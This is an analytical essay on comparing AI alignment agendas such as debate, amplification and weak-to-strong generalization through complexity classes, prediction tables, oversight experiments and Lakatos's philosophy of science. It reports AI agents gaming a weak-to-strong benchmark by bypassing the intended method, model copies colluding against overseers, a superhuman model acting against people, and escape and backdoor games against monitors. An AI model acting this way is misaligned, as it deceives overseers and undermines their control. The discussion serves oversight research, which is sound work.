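The results are only lower bounds for many of the methods, so a better strategy may reach a larger class. Hubinger's results changed quickly for this reason. In May 2020, his overview of 11 proposals placed recursive reward modeling and approval-based amplification in NP. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* soon raised both to PSPACE, the same class as debate and the basic form of imitative amplification. By July 22, a revised list had raised all of these except debate to EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Most computer scientists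 believe EXP is larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.

A reviewer who relied on matching classes would have concluded that debate and recursive reward modeling were different in May, the same a few weeks later, and different again by late July. The conclusion would have changed because Hubinger found better strategies for the human to follow, even though the proposals stayed the same.

The step from PSPACE to EXP depends on a detail of the proofs, namely what each question describes. In the earlier proof, the human simulates a computer by passing a description of its entire memory from each question to the next, so the memory has to be small enough to write down. In the later proof, each question is about a single memory cell at a single moment, and the human answers it by asking about a few cells one moment earlier. The questions therefore stay short even when the chain of questions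 is exponentially long.

A single mistake can break a chain like that. With a million steps, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the whole chain would be right only about 37% of the time. The proof avoids this problem by assuming optimal models. But amplification needs errors to stay small over many rounds, so the proof assumes one of the claims that most needs testing.

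Variants of the same method can also fall in different classes. On Hubinger's lists, debate moves from PSPACE to NEXP if debaters can cross-examine earlier copies of each other. Imitative amplification can solve any problem a computer can solve if the human and the model may pass each other pointers to texts too long to read. A difference in class is therefore not enough to separate two agendas, because it would make each of these variants an agenda of its own.

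Very different methods can share a complexity class. By a well-known theorem, a judge who asks randomly chosen questions of one untrusted machine can solve every problem in PSPACE, as debate can. This method turns the problem into equations and checks them at random points, with no opposing debater or tree of human decisions. It requires the judge's own reasoning to be available as an explicit program. If the judge relies on a black box that gives answers by a process nobody can write down, the method generally can't solve every problem that debate can. Human judgment is more like the black box, so the single-machine method is a poor substitute for debate even though the two share a class.

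Readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disputed how the analysis applies to real systems. One argued that no physical machine can efficiently solve problems beyond P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, so nobody could build the ideal models in the proofs. Another thought it was still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, but pointed out that complexity classes describe human abilities poorly. A person can solve very small cases of a problem that is hard in general, but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P. Hubinger wrote that the difference between reaching NP and reaching NEXP might be very small in practice.

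The complexity classes are most useful for finding limits. Since unaided judging reaches only NP, debate could probably solve, in principle, some problems that unaided judging could not. This would be a good reason to study debate even if current models were far from optimal.

Two methods in the same complexity class could solve the same problems if the models were perfect and the judge never made mistakes. They may still need different abilities from people and fail for different reasons, which the complexity class doesn't reflect. Debate could fail because a debater can exploit judges' blind spots, and amplification could fail because people cannot find the right subquestions.

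## Step four: look for evidence that would separate two agendas

The fourth step is to list findings that would count against one agenda and ask whether each would also count against the other. If the two agendas are the same idea, they share a hard core, so a result that undermines one's core must also undermine the other's. A result that refutes only one core therefore shows that the agendas are distinct.

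A result that counts against both agendas is much weaker evidence, because different ideas can share a weakness. Almost any method that learns from people would suffer if people didn't know what they wanted. The result also has to bear on an agenda's core claim, not just on how someone built the system. For example, DPO's trouble with paraphrased answers doesn't make DPO a separate idea from ordinary reward modeling, because the problem doesn't bear on the claim they share.

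### How to build a prediction table

A prediction table has agendas as columns and possible findings as rows. Each row states what someone would observe if a core claim from step two were false, worded as a fact about people or models. For example, "judges share a bias" could count against any method with a judge, but "debate does not work" is useless as a row because it can only count against debate.

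The reviewer then fills in the cells, with reasons, before looking at any results. A reviewer who already knows that an experiment went badly for debate may be tempted to invent reasons why amplification would have avoided the same problem.

In this table, "fails" means the core claim would be false for the questions the finding covers. "Reward modeling" means the plain version, without AI assistance for the judge.

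| Finding | Reward modeling | Amplification | Debate | Weak-to-strong generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges share a bias | Fails: the reward model learns the bias as part of what people want. | Depends on whether the bias affects the smallest questions or the way people combine answers. | Depends on whether an opponent can argue the judge out of the bias. | Probably fails: a consistent error is easy for the student to copy. |
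| Questions resist decomposition | Survives: people judge the whole result. | Fails: a team of copies does no better than one copy. | Depends on whether debaters can still narrow the dispute to something the judge can settle. | Survives: the student learns from labels on whole examples. |
| Nobody can locate the flaw in an argument | Survives if people can judge the result without following the argument. | At risk: later copies learn an error that nobody can correct, although nobody gains by hiding it. | Fails: an opponent has to show the judge the false step. | Survives: nobody has to check an argument. |
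| Judge and policy make the same mistakes | Fails: the judge rewards the mistakes. | Fails: extra copies repeat the mistake and the person accepts it. | Fails: neither the debaters nor the judge notices the mistake. | Fails: the student has nothing better to put in place of a wrong label. |
| Debaters collude | Survives: there are no debaters. | Survives as worded, but see below. | Fails: nobody exposes the lies. | Survives: there are no debaters. |

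The wording of a row can hide a weakness that both agendas share. Amplification has no debaters, so collusion between debaters cannot hurt it. But if debaters collude because copies of a model tend to work together against their overseer, the copies in amplification may do so too. If you reword the finding as "copies of a model collude against their overseer", both agendas fail.

A vague row can also hide a difference between agendas. "Questions resist decomposition" might mean that no useful subquestions exist, which would hurt both debate and amplification, or that useful subquestions exist but people cannot think of them, which would hurt ordinary amplification more than debate. Only the second finding would help distinguish the two agendas.

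The row about shared mistakes doesn't help distinguish the four agendas, since they all fail there. It still matters to a funder, because backing all four would give no protection against shared mistakes.

The columns for reward modeling and weak-to-strong generalization are almost the same. Either they are the same idea or the table is missing a row that would distinguish them.

### How weak-to-strong generalization works

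Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a strong model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included.
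3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the supervisor and this ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46.

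A student model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Burns and colleagues suggest that this is because a strong model has already picked up most of what it needs from the text it was first trained on. For example, a model that can write complicated code has probably learned, to some degree, to distinguish code that follows the user's instructions from code that doesn't. The labels then only have to indicate what the user wants to know.

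In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when it learned from a GPT-2-level supervisor. Burns and colleagues then changed the training objective to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, and recovered nearly 80%. None of their methods worked on every task. In reward modeling, where the student predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

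Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that, in an idealized setting, the student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount by which the student still disagrees with the supervisor's labels after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the remaining disagreement is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15. A student that copied every label would gain nothing. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in experiments where the student was much stronger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

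Reward modeling and weak-to-strong generalization use much the same training step but rest on different claims about it, so evidence could separate them. If researchers find that student models reproduce their supervisors' mistakes, weak-to-strong generalization fails, but reward modeling still works wherever people judge well, because it only needs to copy good judgments faithfully. If people often judge wrongly but students reliably learn to do better, ordinary reward modeling loses its justification and weak-to-strong generalization succeeds.

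### What became of the 2023 result

Later work has mostly changed the protective belt. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correct answers to train a network that predicts which of the supervisor's labels are reliable. The student learns only from the labels predicted to be reliable, and the procedure can repeat with successively stronger students. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful examples from noisily labeled data to train a reward model for reasoning in biology. Both still aim for a student that outperforms its supervisor, but they also filter the labels, so a good result depends less on the student's ability to overcome bad ones.

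The highest scores come from AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, tasks they had not used to develop it.

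The result did not carry over to a much larger model. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. The evidence so far supports the core claim on small models, but not clearly at the scale where developers would need it.

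### Whether relying on generalization makes a different core

Debate and amplification aim to give the model better feedback, while weak-to-strong generalization aims to get the model to learn the right thing from poor feedback. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, a coauthor of the 2023 paper, wrote that either approach could in principle be enough if the other failed. If he is right, the two approaches have different cores, since no single claim is essential to both.

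Ansh Radhakrishnan also called them "orthogonal approaches to the same problem" in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, but argued that researchers should treat them as one research direction. He reasoned that researchers can mix the two freely and should compare any new technique with the best of either kind. This is good advice for designing experiments, but it doesn't mean that the approaches rely on the same claim.

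Published descriptions do little to separate these agendas. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) groups weak-to-strong generalization with amplification and recursive reward modeling because they all aim to let weaker systems oversee stronger ones. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes scalable oversight as one approach to weak-to-strong generalization. Both papers group the agendas by the problem they share.

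Testing the approaches against deceptive models might separate them further. Leike wrote that using weak-to-strong generalization on tasks nobody can evaluate requires a "leap of faith on generalization", and that a superhuman model could probably detect when people were taking it. That would be a natural time for the model to act against them. A commenter on Radhakrishnan's post expected some scalable oversight techniques, but no weak-to-strong techniques, to pass tests in which the model tries to defeat them. Nobody in the exchange had run such a test. The prediction would make a useful extra row because it specifies which agenda should fail.

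Developers can still combine the approaches. For instance, Leike suggested having people use AI assistance to compare answers, then using a weak-to-strong technique to train a reward model on their choices. If this worked, the success might be due to both approaches or only one, so the developers would also need to test each alone.

### Putting several methods on one scale

After making a prediction table, researchers still need to run experiments to check it. Several groups have designed tests that apply to more than one method.

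#### Sandwiching

The design described in step one, in which non-experts oversee a model and experts check the result, is called sandwiching because the model's abilities lie between those of the two groups. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and researchers still use it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and cannot review the code.

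The best-known result is from Bowman and colleagues, whose technique was simply to let people chat with the model. On the exam questions, people alone and the model alone each scored 57.2%, and the model scored 65.6% when prompted in the best way. People with the model scored 75.4%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. The experiment was small, with 100 questions and four participants per task after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not do.

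Applying the PGR formula to the scores of people alone, people with the model, and experts gives 18.2 / 32.8, or about 0.55. This is close to the 0.46 in the earlier example, but the causes have little in common. Bowman and colleagues' participants gave better answers because the model helped them, whereas nobody improved the labels in the weak-to-strong experiment.

Even the model's help may not have worked as intended. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the exam data in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had longer conversations with the model. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

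By a rough calculation, participants could have scored as well as they did with the model without ever catching it in a mistake. Suppose they knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest. Alone, they would score about 57%, as they did. If they instead accepted the model's answer whenever they did not know, and it was right on 57% of those questions, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is almost exactly what they scored with the model.

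This strategy stops helping once the model knows everything that the people know. Recchia and colleagues tested simple protocols with 192 participants, using difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and found no overall advantage. In a second study, participants who researched the system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This is the kind of evidence needed for the row on shared bias, since a majority vote would not remove a mistake that most judges make.

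#### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. A judge that believed whatever the model said would provide no oversight, but it would usually be right because today's models usually tell the truth on the questions being judged.

The alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better the model does by arguing for the truth. The model argues for the correct answer and, separately, for a wrong one, and each time the judge gives a probability that the answer is right. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the score is zero.

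Debate scored highest in a small test on 100 grade-school math problems. The stand-in for RLHF, in which the judge reads a single argument for one answer, did no better than a judge that ignored the argument. The test used only one judge model, and the researchers had to instruct the other models to argue for false answers. A model that had learned during training to deceive might be more persuasive.

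#### Scaling laws

A single score also gives little information about stronger models. Engels and colleagues tried to measure the trend by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to escape oversight. They gave many models an Elo rating, as used in chess, for each role and compared these ratings with each model's general ability. In their debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. The other games involve finding a hidden enemy in a group, finding a backdoor in code, and stopping an AI system from escaping in a role-play.

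They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91%. The estimates allowed for a chain of overseers, each checking a slightly stronger model. They were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the hidden-enemy game, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape exercise.

Debate's apparently large lead over the other games is hard to interpret because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time, whereas a random player in the other games almost never wins. Changes in performance with general ability are easier to compare. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at defeating the judge. With backdoors, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender. However, none of the games tests amplification or reward modeling, and Engels and colleagues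 did not study collusion between debaters.

### Correlated errors between judge and policy

Goel and colleagues provide the best evidence on the row about shared mistakes. They could not simply count how often two models agree, because accurate models often agree by chance. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions. If they actually match on 91%, they have half of the possible agreement beyond chance, since (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' measure works similarly, but it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

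One study found that AI judges favor models that make mistakes like their own. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71% correct and another developer's model as 67% correct, although the second model had scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy.

In weak-to-strong training, the student also gained less when it was more similar to its supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in their accuracy, so similarity explains only part of the pattern. Across 130 models, more capable ones also tended to make more similar mistakes.

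These findings bear directly on weak-to-strong generalization and on reward models trained with AI judges. They are only suggestive for debate and amplification, which Goel and colleagues did not test. They also compared models only with other models, so they did not measure whether human judges share a policy's mistakes.

They suggest that funders could use the same measurement to check whether research agendas differ. Funders could train copies of a model with two safety methods and compare the mistakes that remain. They cite a finding that a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge works much like training them to refuse requests, although its inventors had proposed it as an additional safeguard. Similar mistakes would be a reason to investigate further, but they could also come from the original model, so the comparison needs a copy trained with neither method as a baseline.

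### What a difference in scores can mean

A method may score badly because its core claim is false or because its implementation was poor. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) discusses an experiment in which debate helped the judge only a little. The researchers who ran it suspected this was partly because they had not trained their models to debate. If so, the low score is weak evidence against debate's core claim, which is about skilled debaters.

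The scaling results for backdoors show a similar problem. More capable models won more often as attackers, but only because they were better at writing backdoors that worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no harder to detect, so the trend reflects programming skill rather than skill at deceiving the Guard.

Equal scores can also mislead. One of Wen and colleagues' four baselines tries to improve feedback by training the strong model to write critiques that help its weak teacher. A high PGR for that method would support a different claim from a high PGR for training on the original labels. Some agents also scored well without using either method. One ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to a math problem, because that answer was usually correct. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

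Even a properly measured PGR can combine gains from what the student already knew with gains from what the supervisor taught it. Goel and colleagues found that students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the ceiling model got right, which fits the idea that they drew on existing knowledge. Students also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the ceiling model got wrong, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since tasks of this kind often have only two options. But any gain that does come from teaching will shrink as supervisors have less left to teach the student.

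An experiment can separate these causes if it reports the accuracy of both the labels and the student. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time without help. If assistance raises this to 85% and a student trained on the new labels also scores 85%, better feedback explains the student's score, which supports the method of assistance. If the labels stay at 70% and the student still reaches 85%, the student did better than its feedback, which supports weak-to-strong generalization.

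## Step five: settle in advance what would count as progress

Two agendas can rest on different ideas and both be stuck. Researchers on a stuck agenda still publish, and they usually have an explanation for each bad result. Lakatos's account of progress helps distinguish explanations that add something to an agenda from those that only protect it. It works best if researchers write down what they expect before they run a test.

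### Lakatos's two conditions

Lakatos set two conditions for progress in a research programme. Each new version of a theory must predict something that the previous version did not, and some of these new predictions must come true. A programme that fails either is degenerating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a programme can meet both even if experiments refute every theory in it.

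As Branahl (2024) points out in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, Lakatos wanted new predictions at every step but required confirmation only "intermittently". For example, an astronomer who blames an unseen planet for a strange orbit has to say at once where to look for it, but the search may fail several times before anyone can fairly call the programme degenerating.

Lakatos's main example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists predicted that the working class would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society. When neither happened, they explained each failure with a new hypothesis. Lakatos complained that these hypotheses were "cooked up" after the event and led to no successful new predictions.

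### What makes a prediction new

Lakatos originally counted a prediction as new only if nobody knew the result and neither a rival theory nor common sense would have led people to expect it. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate when a comet would return, and it arrived on schedule. Descartes's theory could not produce such a precise date.

Under this definition, Einstein's theory got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the problem for nearly a century. To fix this, Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed that a known fact can still count as new if no rival predicts it and nobody designed the theory's core to explain it. Lakatos accepted the amendment. Einstein had been working on other problems, so Mercury's orbit counted in his theory's favor.

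According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), philosophers use the term "accommodation" for a result that a theory's authors already knew. They disagree about whether an accommodation supports a theory less than a prediction does. *State of the field* reports that several philosophers after Zahar also rejected the requirement that a prediction come before the evidence. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* denies that the order matters in itself.

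Zahar's sense of novelty is the most useful one for alignment, because researchers often test methods on existing datasets. When Anthropic's AI agents tuned a weak-to-strong method on chat preferences, their high score on that dataset was an accommodation. Their math and coding scores were novel in Zahar's sense, because the agents had not used those tasks to develop the method.

Whether a prediction came before the result still matters, because it is evidence of what researchers used to make the prediction. Readers can rarely tell which results a team had seen when it settled on a method, or how many versions it tried. A dated prediction removes most of that doubt.

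For a prediction to count in its method's favor, a team also has to specify how much better judges will do with the method than with the same AI assistant alone. If judges become 10 points more accurate after the team replaces its assistant with a newer model, that is weak support for the method, because almost anyone would have expected some improvement, whatever they thought of the method.

### Repairs that only protect a claim

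People call a repair ad hoc when its only purpose is to save a theory. Votsis writes in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters within* that the philosopher Karl Popper defined an ad hoc hypothesis as one that adds no testable content.

It can be hard to tell whether a hypothesis can be tested independently. The standard versions of string theory, a proposed theory of all the fundamental forces, require ten dimensions, but we observe only four. Physicists therefore assumed that the other six are curled up too small to see. In *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation*, Johansson and Matsubara (2009) say this assumption would be ad hoc if nobody could test it independently. They suspect that it is ad hoc, but conclude that the question can't be settled yet because someone may still find a test.

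Lakatos used the term more broadly. For him, a repair could also be ad hoc if its new predictions all failed, or if it had nothing to do with the programme's positive heuristic. Imagine that judges in an oversight experiment do badly on long documents:

- The team says that the judges were tired, but does not say what would happen if they rested. This adds nothing anyone can test.
- The team predicts that judges will do better in shorter sessions, and they do not. The repair had testable content, but the test went against it.
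- The team programs the system to refuse the particular questions that caused trouble. The error rate falls as predicted, but the patch has nothing to do with why the method was supposed to work.

A patch like the last one may be worth installing because it makes the product safer, but it is not evidence for the agenda's core claim.

### Extending a claim and narrowing it

A change to an alignment proposal is progressive if it extends the core claim to new tasks, less expert judges or more capable policies before anyone tests the extension, and tests then support at least part of it. A change is degenerating if it narrows the claim until it fits the results already obtained.

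Some kinds of narrowing are worse than others, as Lakatos showed in his work on mathematics. For many solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame made of four pieces that meet diagonally at the corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

One repair is to restrict the formula to solids without holes. Anyone can check for holes before counting, so the restricted formula still makes predictions, but it excludes some solids that satisfy the original formula, such as a cube with a square hole drilled through it (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). Restricting the formula to solids for which it holds is much worse, because it then cannot fail and predicts nothing.

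Alignment researchers can repair a claim by restricting it, but the restriction is useful only if someone can tell in advance which cases it covers. "The method works on questions that an expert could answer in an hour" is useful because someone can sort new questions before testing them. "The method works when judges are not misled" is useless if nobody can tell in advance when judges will be misled.

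Even a useful restriction may give up too much. If a team wants to oversee systems far beyond human ability, a method that works only on questions that take an hour to answer does not achieve that goal. The reviewer should then record that only the narrower claim has survived.

### A ledger of repairs

A reviewer can track this in a ledger with four columns: the failure, the repair, the new prediction and the outcome. Researchers should fill in and date the first three before testing the repair. In this invented example, a team wants people to be able to judge AI-written summaries of contracts too long for them to read.

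| Failure | Repair | New prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges overlook a serious omission in 30% of summaries. | A second model lists clauses that the summary leaves out. | Judges will overlook omissions in under 10% of summaries of contracts, and also of insurance policies, which the team did not use to develop the repair. With extra time but no list, they will still do so in over 20%. | 6% for contracts, 7% for insurance policies, 26% with extra time alone |
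| The team adopts a more capable summarizer, and judges miss misleading wording in 35% of summaries. | The summarizer must quote the clause behind each statement. | Judges will miss misleading wording in under 15% of summaries. | 33% |
| Judges still miss misleading wording. | The team now says that the method works for summaries without misleading wording. | None | Nothing to test |

The list of missing clauses was a progressive change because it extended the method to another kind of document, and the comparison with extra time ruled out the simplest rival explanation. Requiring quotations was a reasonable idea that failed. One such failure does not make an agenda degenerating, but a long run of them would. The final change is degenerating because nobody can identify the summaries it covers without first doing the job that judges failed to do.

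The team should also decide in advance how many summaries to test. In a sample of 50, a rate of 6% means three mistakes, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 16%, so it would not establish that the rate is under 10%. In a sample of 500, the range would be about 4% to 8%.

### Agendas that nobody can test yet

Branahl argues that some programmes are neither progressing nor degenerating, because nobody can currently test them. He calls a programme stagnant if it meets four criteria:

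1. Its researchers recognize the lack of confirmed predictions as a problem.
2. No rival is doing better.
3. The obstacle is an outside limit, such as cost or technology, and not a mistake in the theory.
4. The work is too valuable to abandon.

His examples come from fundamental physics, where some theories would need experiments that nobody can build or afford.

Outside limits can last a long time. If the earth orbits the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, but had no instruments precise enough to detect it until 1838.

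Claims about controlling AI systems far more capable than people could be stagnant in Branahl's sense. But most agendas also make claims that researchers can test on current models, and an outside limit does not excuse failing those tests. Branahl also treats strong social support and continued funding as signs of scientific value, which would make it too easy for a popular agenda to pass as stagnant. A team that says its claim is untestable for now should specify what would make it testable, such as a model that reliably does a particular task its judges cannot do.

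Laudan instead proposed measuring progress by counting the problems a theory solves, weighted by importance, and subtracting the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. This gives credit for solving a known problem, which is often all a developer wants. It is also easy to manipulate, since a team can divide one failure into five and claim to have solved five problems. Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it is more helpful. He thought people should accept the theory that has solved the most so far, but could reasonably work on the one that is improving fastest. Similarly, a developer may rely on an established method while a funder supports a newer one.

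Some alignment researchers apply an even looser standard. The forum post *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* recommends asking whether a line of work will lead to better ones, as well as whether it is tractable now. It describes a researcher who thought his own approach was wrong but likely to lead to a better one. He thought the right one was perhaps three steps away. By this standard, even an agenda with a false core claim could be worth funding. The post acknowledges that people may be bad at judging whether work will lead to better approaches. To enter such a hope in the ledger, an agenda's proponents would have to name a specific result that the work should give later researchers.

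### A precedent for the charge of relabeling

Political scientists have argued at length over whether realism, a school of thought in international relations, has survived by changing its claims and keeping its name. Realism explains international politics mainly through states' competition for power. A well-known realist proposition, associated with Kenneth Waltz, is that states tend to balance against powerful rivals, for example by forming alliances.

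Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, used Lakatos's criterion to argue that research on this proposition was degenerating. He said that realists kept changing their theory, would not specify a true version whose failure would lead them to reject the paradigm, kept adding propositions to explain away flaws, and had few strong findings. Such changes can make a paradigm very hard to refute even if each variant is testable. If one variant predicts that states will unite against a rising power and another predicts that they will join it, some version of realism will survive whichever they do.

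Several of the scholars Vasquez criticized replied in the same journal. Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, objected that Vasquez had grouped realists with very different assumptions into one paradigm, and argued that explanation matters more than prediction. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, said that Vasquez had mistaken disagreement for degeneration and overlooked relevant research, and that historians and philosophers had largely rejected Lakatos's model. Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, accused Vasquez of misstating Lakatos's criteria and of confusing a whole programme with the claim that balancing is common.

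The objections about what belongs to realism are the most serious. If balancing was never part of the core, evidence against it does not refute the programme. Alignment reviewers can avoid this dispute by writing down an agenda's core before accusing it of degenerating. Waltz's emphasis on explanation is less relevant to alignment because developers need to predict how their next model will behave. Walt's point about Lakatos's reputation also matters less, since reviewers can ask for testable repairs without accepting Lakatos's history of science.

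Two years later, Legro and Moravcsik (1999) made a stronger case in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* that the label was misleading. They argued that many self-described realists now explained events by states' preferences, beliefs or international institutions, all of which belonged to rival schools. Little remained of the shared core except the assumptions that states act rationally and have no authority above them, which rival schools could also accept. They agreed with Walt that disagreement among realists is not a sign of degeneration, and they did not consider balancing a strong test of realism.

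If Legro and Moravcsik are right, realists were producing good evidence for their rivals. Few people noticed because realists mostly tested their explanations against other versions of realism. The same can happen in alignment. Suppose a team improves its debate method by having people divide each question into parts first. If the improvement remains when the team removes the opposing debater, the result supports decomposition, even if the paper has "debate" in its title. A ledger that compares a method only with its own earlier versions would not show this.

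### Whether AGI is a degenerating programme

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. People have similarly accused its supporters of weakening the definition whenever AI disappoints them. They say AGI first meant human-level ability in every field, then a certain level of performance on tests, then the ability to do most economically valuable work, and finally whatever current systems can do.

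A change from one group's definition of AGI to another's is not necessarily a retreat, because the definitions come from companies, academics and investors who never shared a theory. OpenAI's charter already used the economic definition in 2018, so the company cannot have adopted it to excuse the failures of later chatbots. Researchers have also responded to good scores by writing harder tests, which raises the standard.

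AGI also has no hard core. Like "scalable oversight", the term names something people want to achieve or understand, and no predictions follow from a definition alone. A particular claim about AGI can have a core, such as the claim that training larger models with existing methods will be enough to produce it. A reviewer could record what supporters of that claim expected from each generation of models and whether they later accepted weaker results. A weaker definition of AGI would then be evidence of degeneration, but only against people who had committed to the stronger one.

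### The objection that verdicts come too late

Feyerabend argued that no one could use Lakatos's criteria to decide when to give up on a research programme. If a programme can reasonably go without confirmation for a time, its supporters can always ask, "why not wait a bit longer?" Branahl sets no general time limit, because "whatever one postulates, Feyerabend wins," and leaves each discipline to judge how long is too long.

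One of Lakatos's own verdicts illustrates the danger. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active collaboration, examined two research programmes that sought to explain why some groups score higher than others on IQ tests. He concluded that the programme attributing the differences to environment was degenerating compared with the one attributing them to heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn published evidence of large gains in IQ scores from one generation to the next. The higher scorers were the children and grandchildren of the lower scorers, so heredity could not explain the gains, and the environmental programme overtook the hereditary one.

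Lakatos conceded that there is no "instant rationality" and that a degenerating programme may recover. He also said that his criteria were for appraising programmes, not for advising scientists or funders, and that people could continue with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. Feyerabend replied that having criteria with no bearing on what anyone should do is hardly different from having none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend and considers the problem still open.

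Stating predictions beforehand doesn't settle whether an agenda will eventually succeed, but it lets readers judge a specific repair without hindsight. If a team predicts that its repair will have judges missing misleading wording in under 15% of summaries by June, and they miss it in 33%, the repair has failed, even if the agenda succeeds 20 years later. The team can wait longer, but it has to record a new prediction and date, and readers can count how often it has done so.

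A funder can act on this record without concluding that an agenda has failed for good. It might reduce support after four failed repairs, leave other funders free to continue, and restore its support if a later prediction comes true. This could still deprive an agenda of money just before it recovers, but a funder with a limited budget takes a similar risk with every proposal it rejects.

Teams may also avoid failed predictions by predicting only what they are sure of. Lakatos's comparison with rivals limits this tactic, since a team gets no credit for a prediction that everyone else would have made.

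### How often papers allow this check

Few alignment papers seem to make this check easy. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, scored eight influential papers on eight principles of good practice, from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met). The eight included OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and four papers on learning from preferences. All eight scored 0 for full reporting. To earn full marks, a paper had to specify its main outcomes beforehand and report failures alongside successes. But this score also covers conflicts of interest and corrections, and Navaie does not separately count the papers that stated predictions in advance.

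In a separate pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. Nine discussed limitations or remaining risks. Such discussion is useful, but it does not commit the authors to any particular result.

These samples are small. Navaie did not choose the eight papers at random, and a second person scored only three of them. Navaie's summary also describes the scores for independent verification as near zero in every group of papers, but three of the four groups averaged between 0.75 and 1. Still, none of the eight papers earned even partial credit for full reporting.

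Navaie proposes stricter rules for work that has more influence. Exploratory papers would have to label their conjectures clearly. Experiments that steer research agendas would also need hypotheses or an analysis plan registered beforehand, and would have to report null results. It makes sense to start a ledger when experiments begin to steer an agenda, since few people can make precise predictions about an idea they have just had.

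For finished experiments, a reviewer has to reconstruct the first three columns from older documents. The founding papers on debate, amplification and reward modeling are a good place to start, because they stated their authors' expectations before most of the experiments took place.

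## Applying the test to debate theory: arguments with a flaw no one can find

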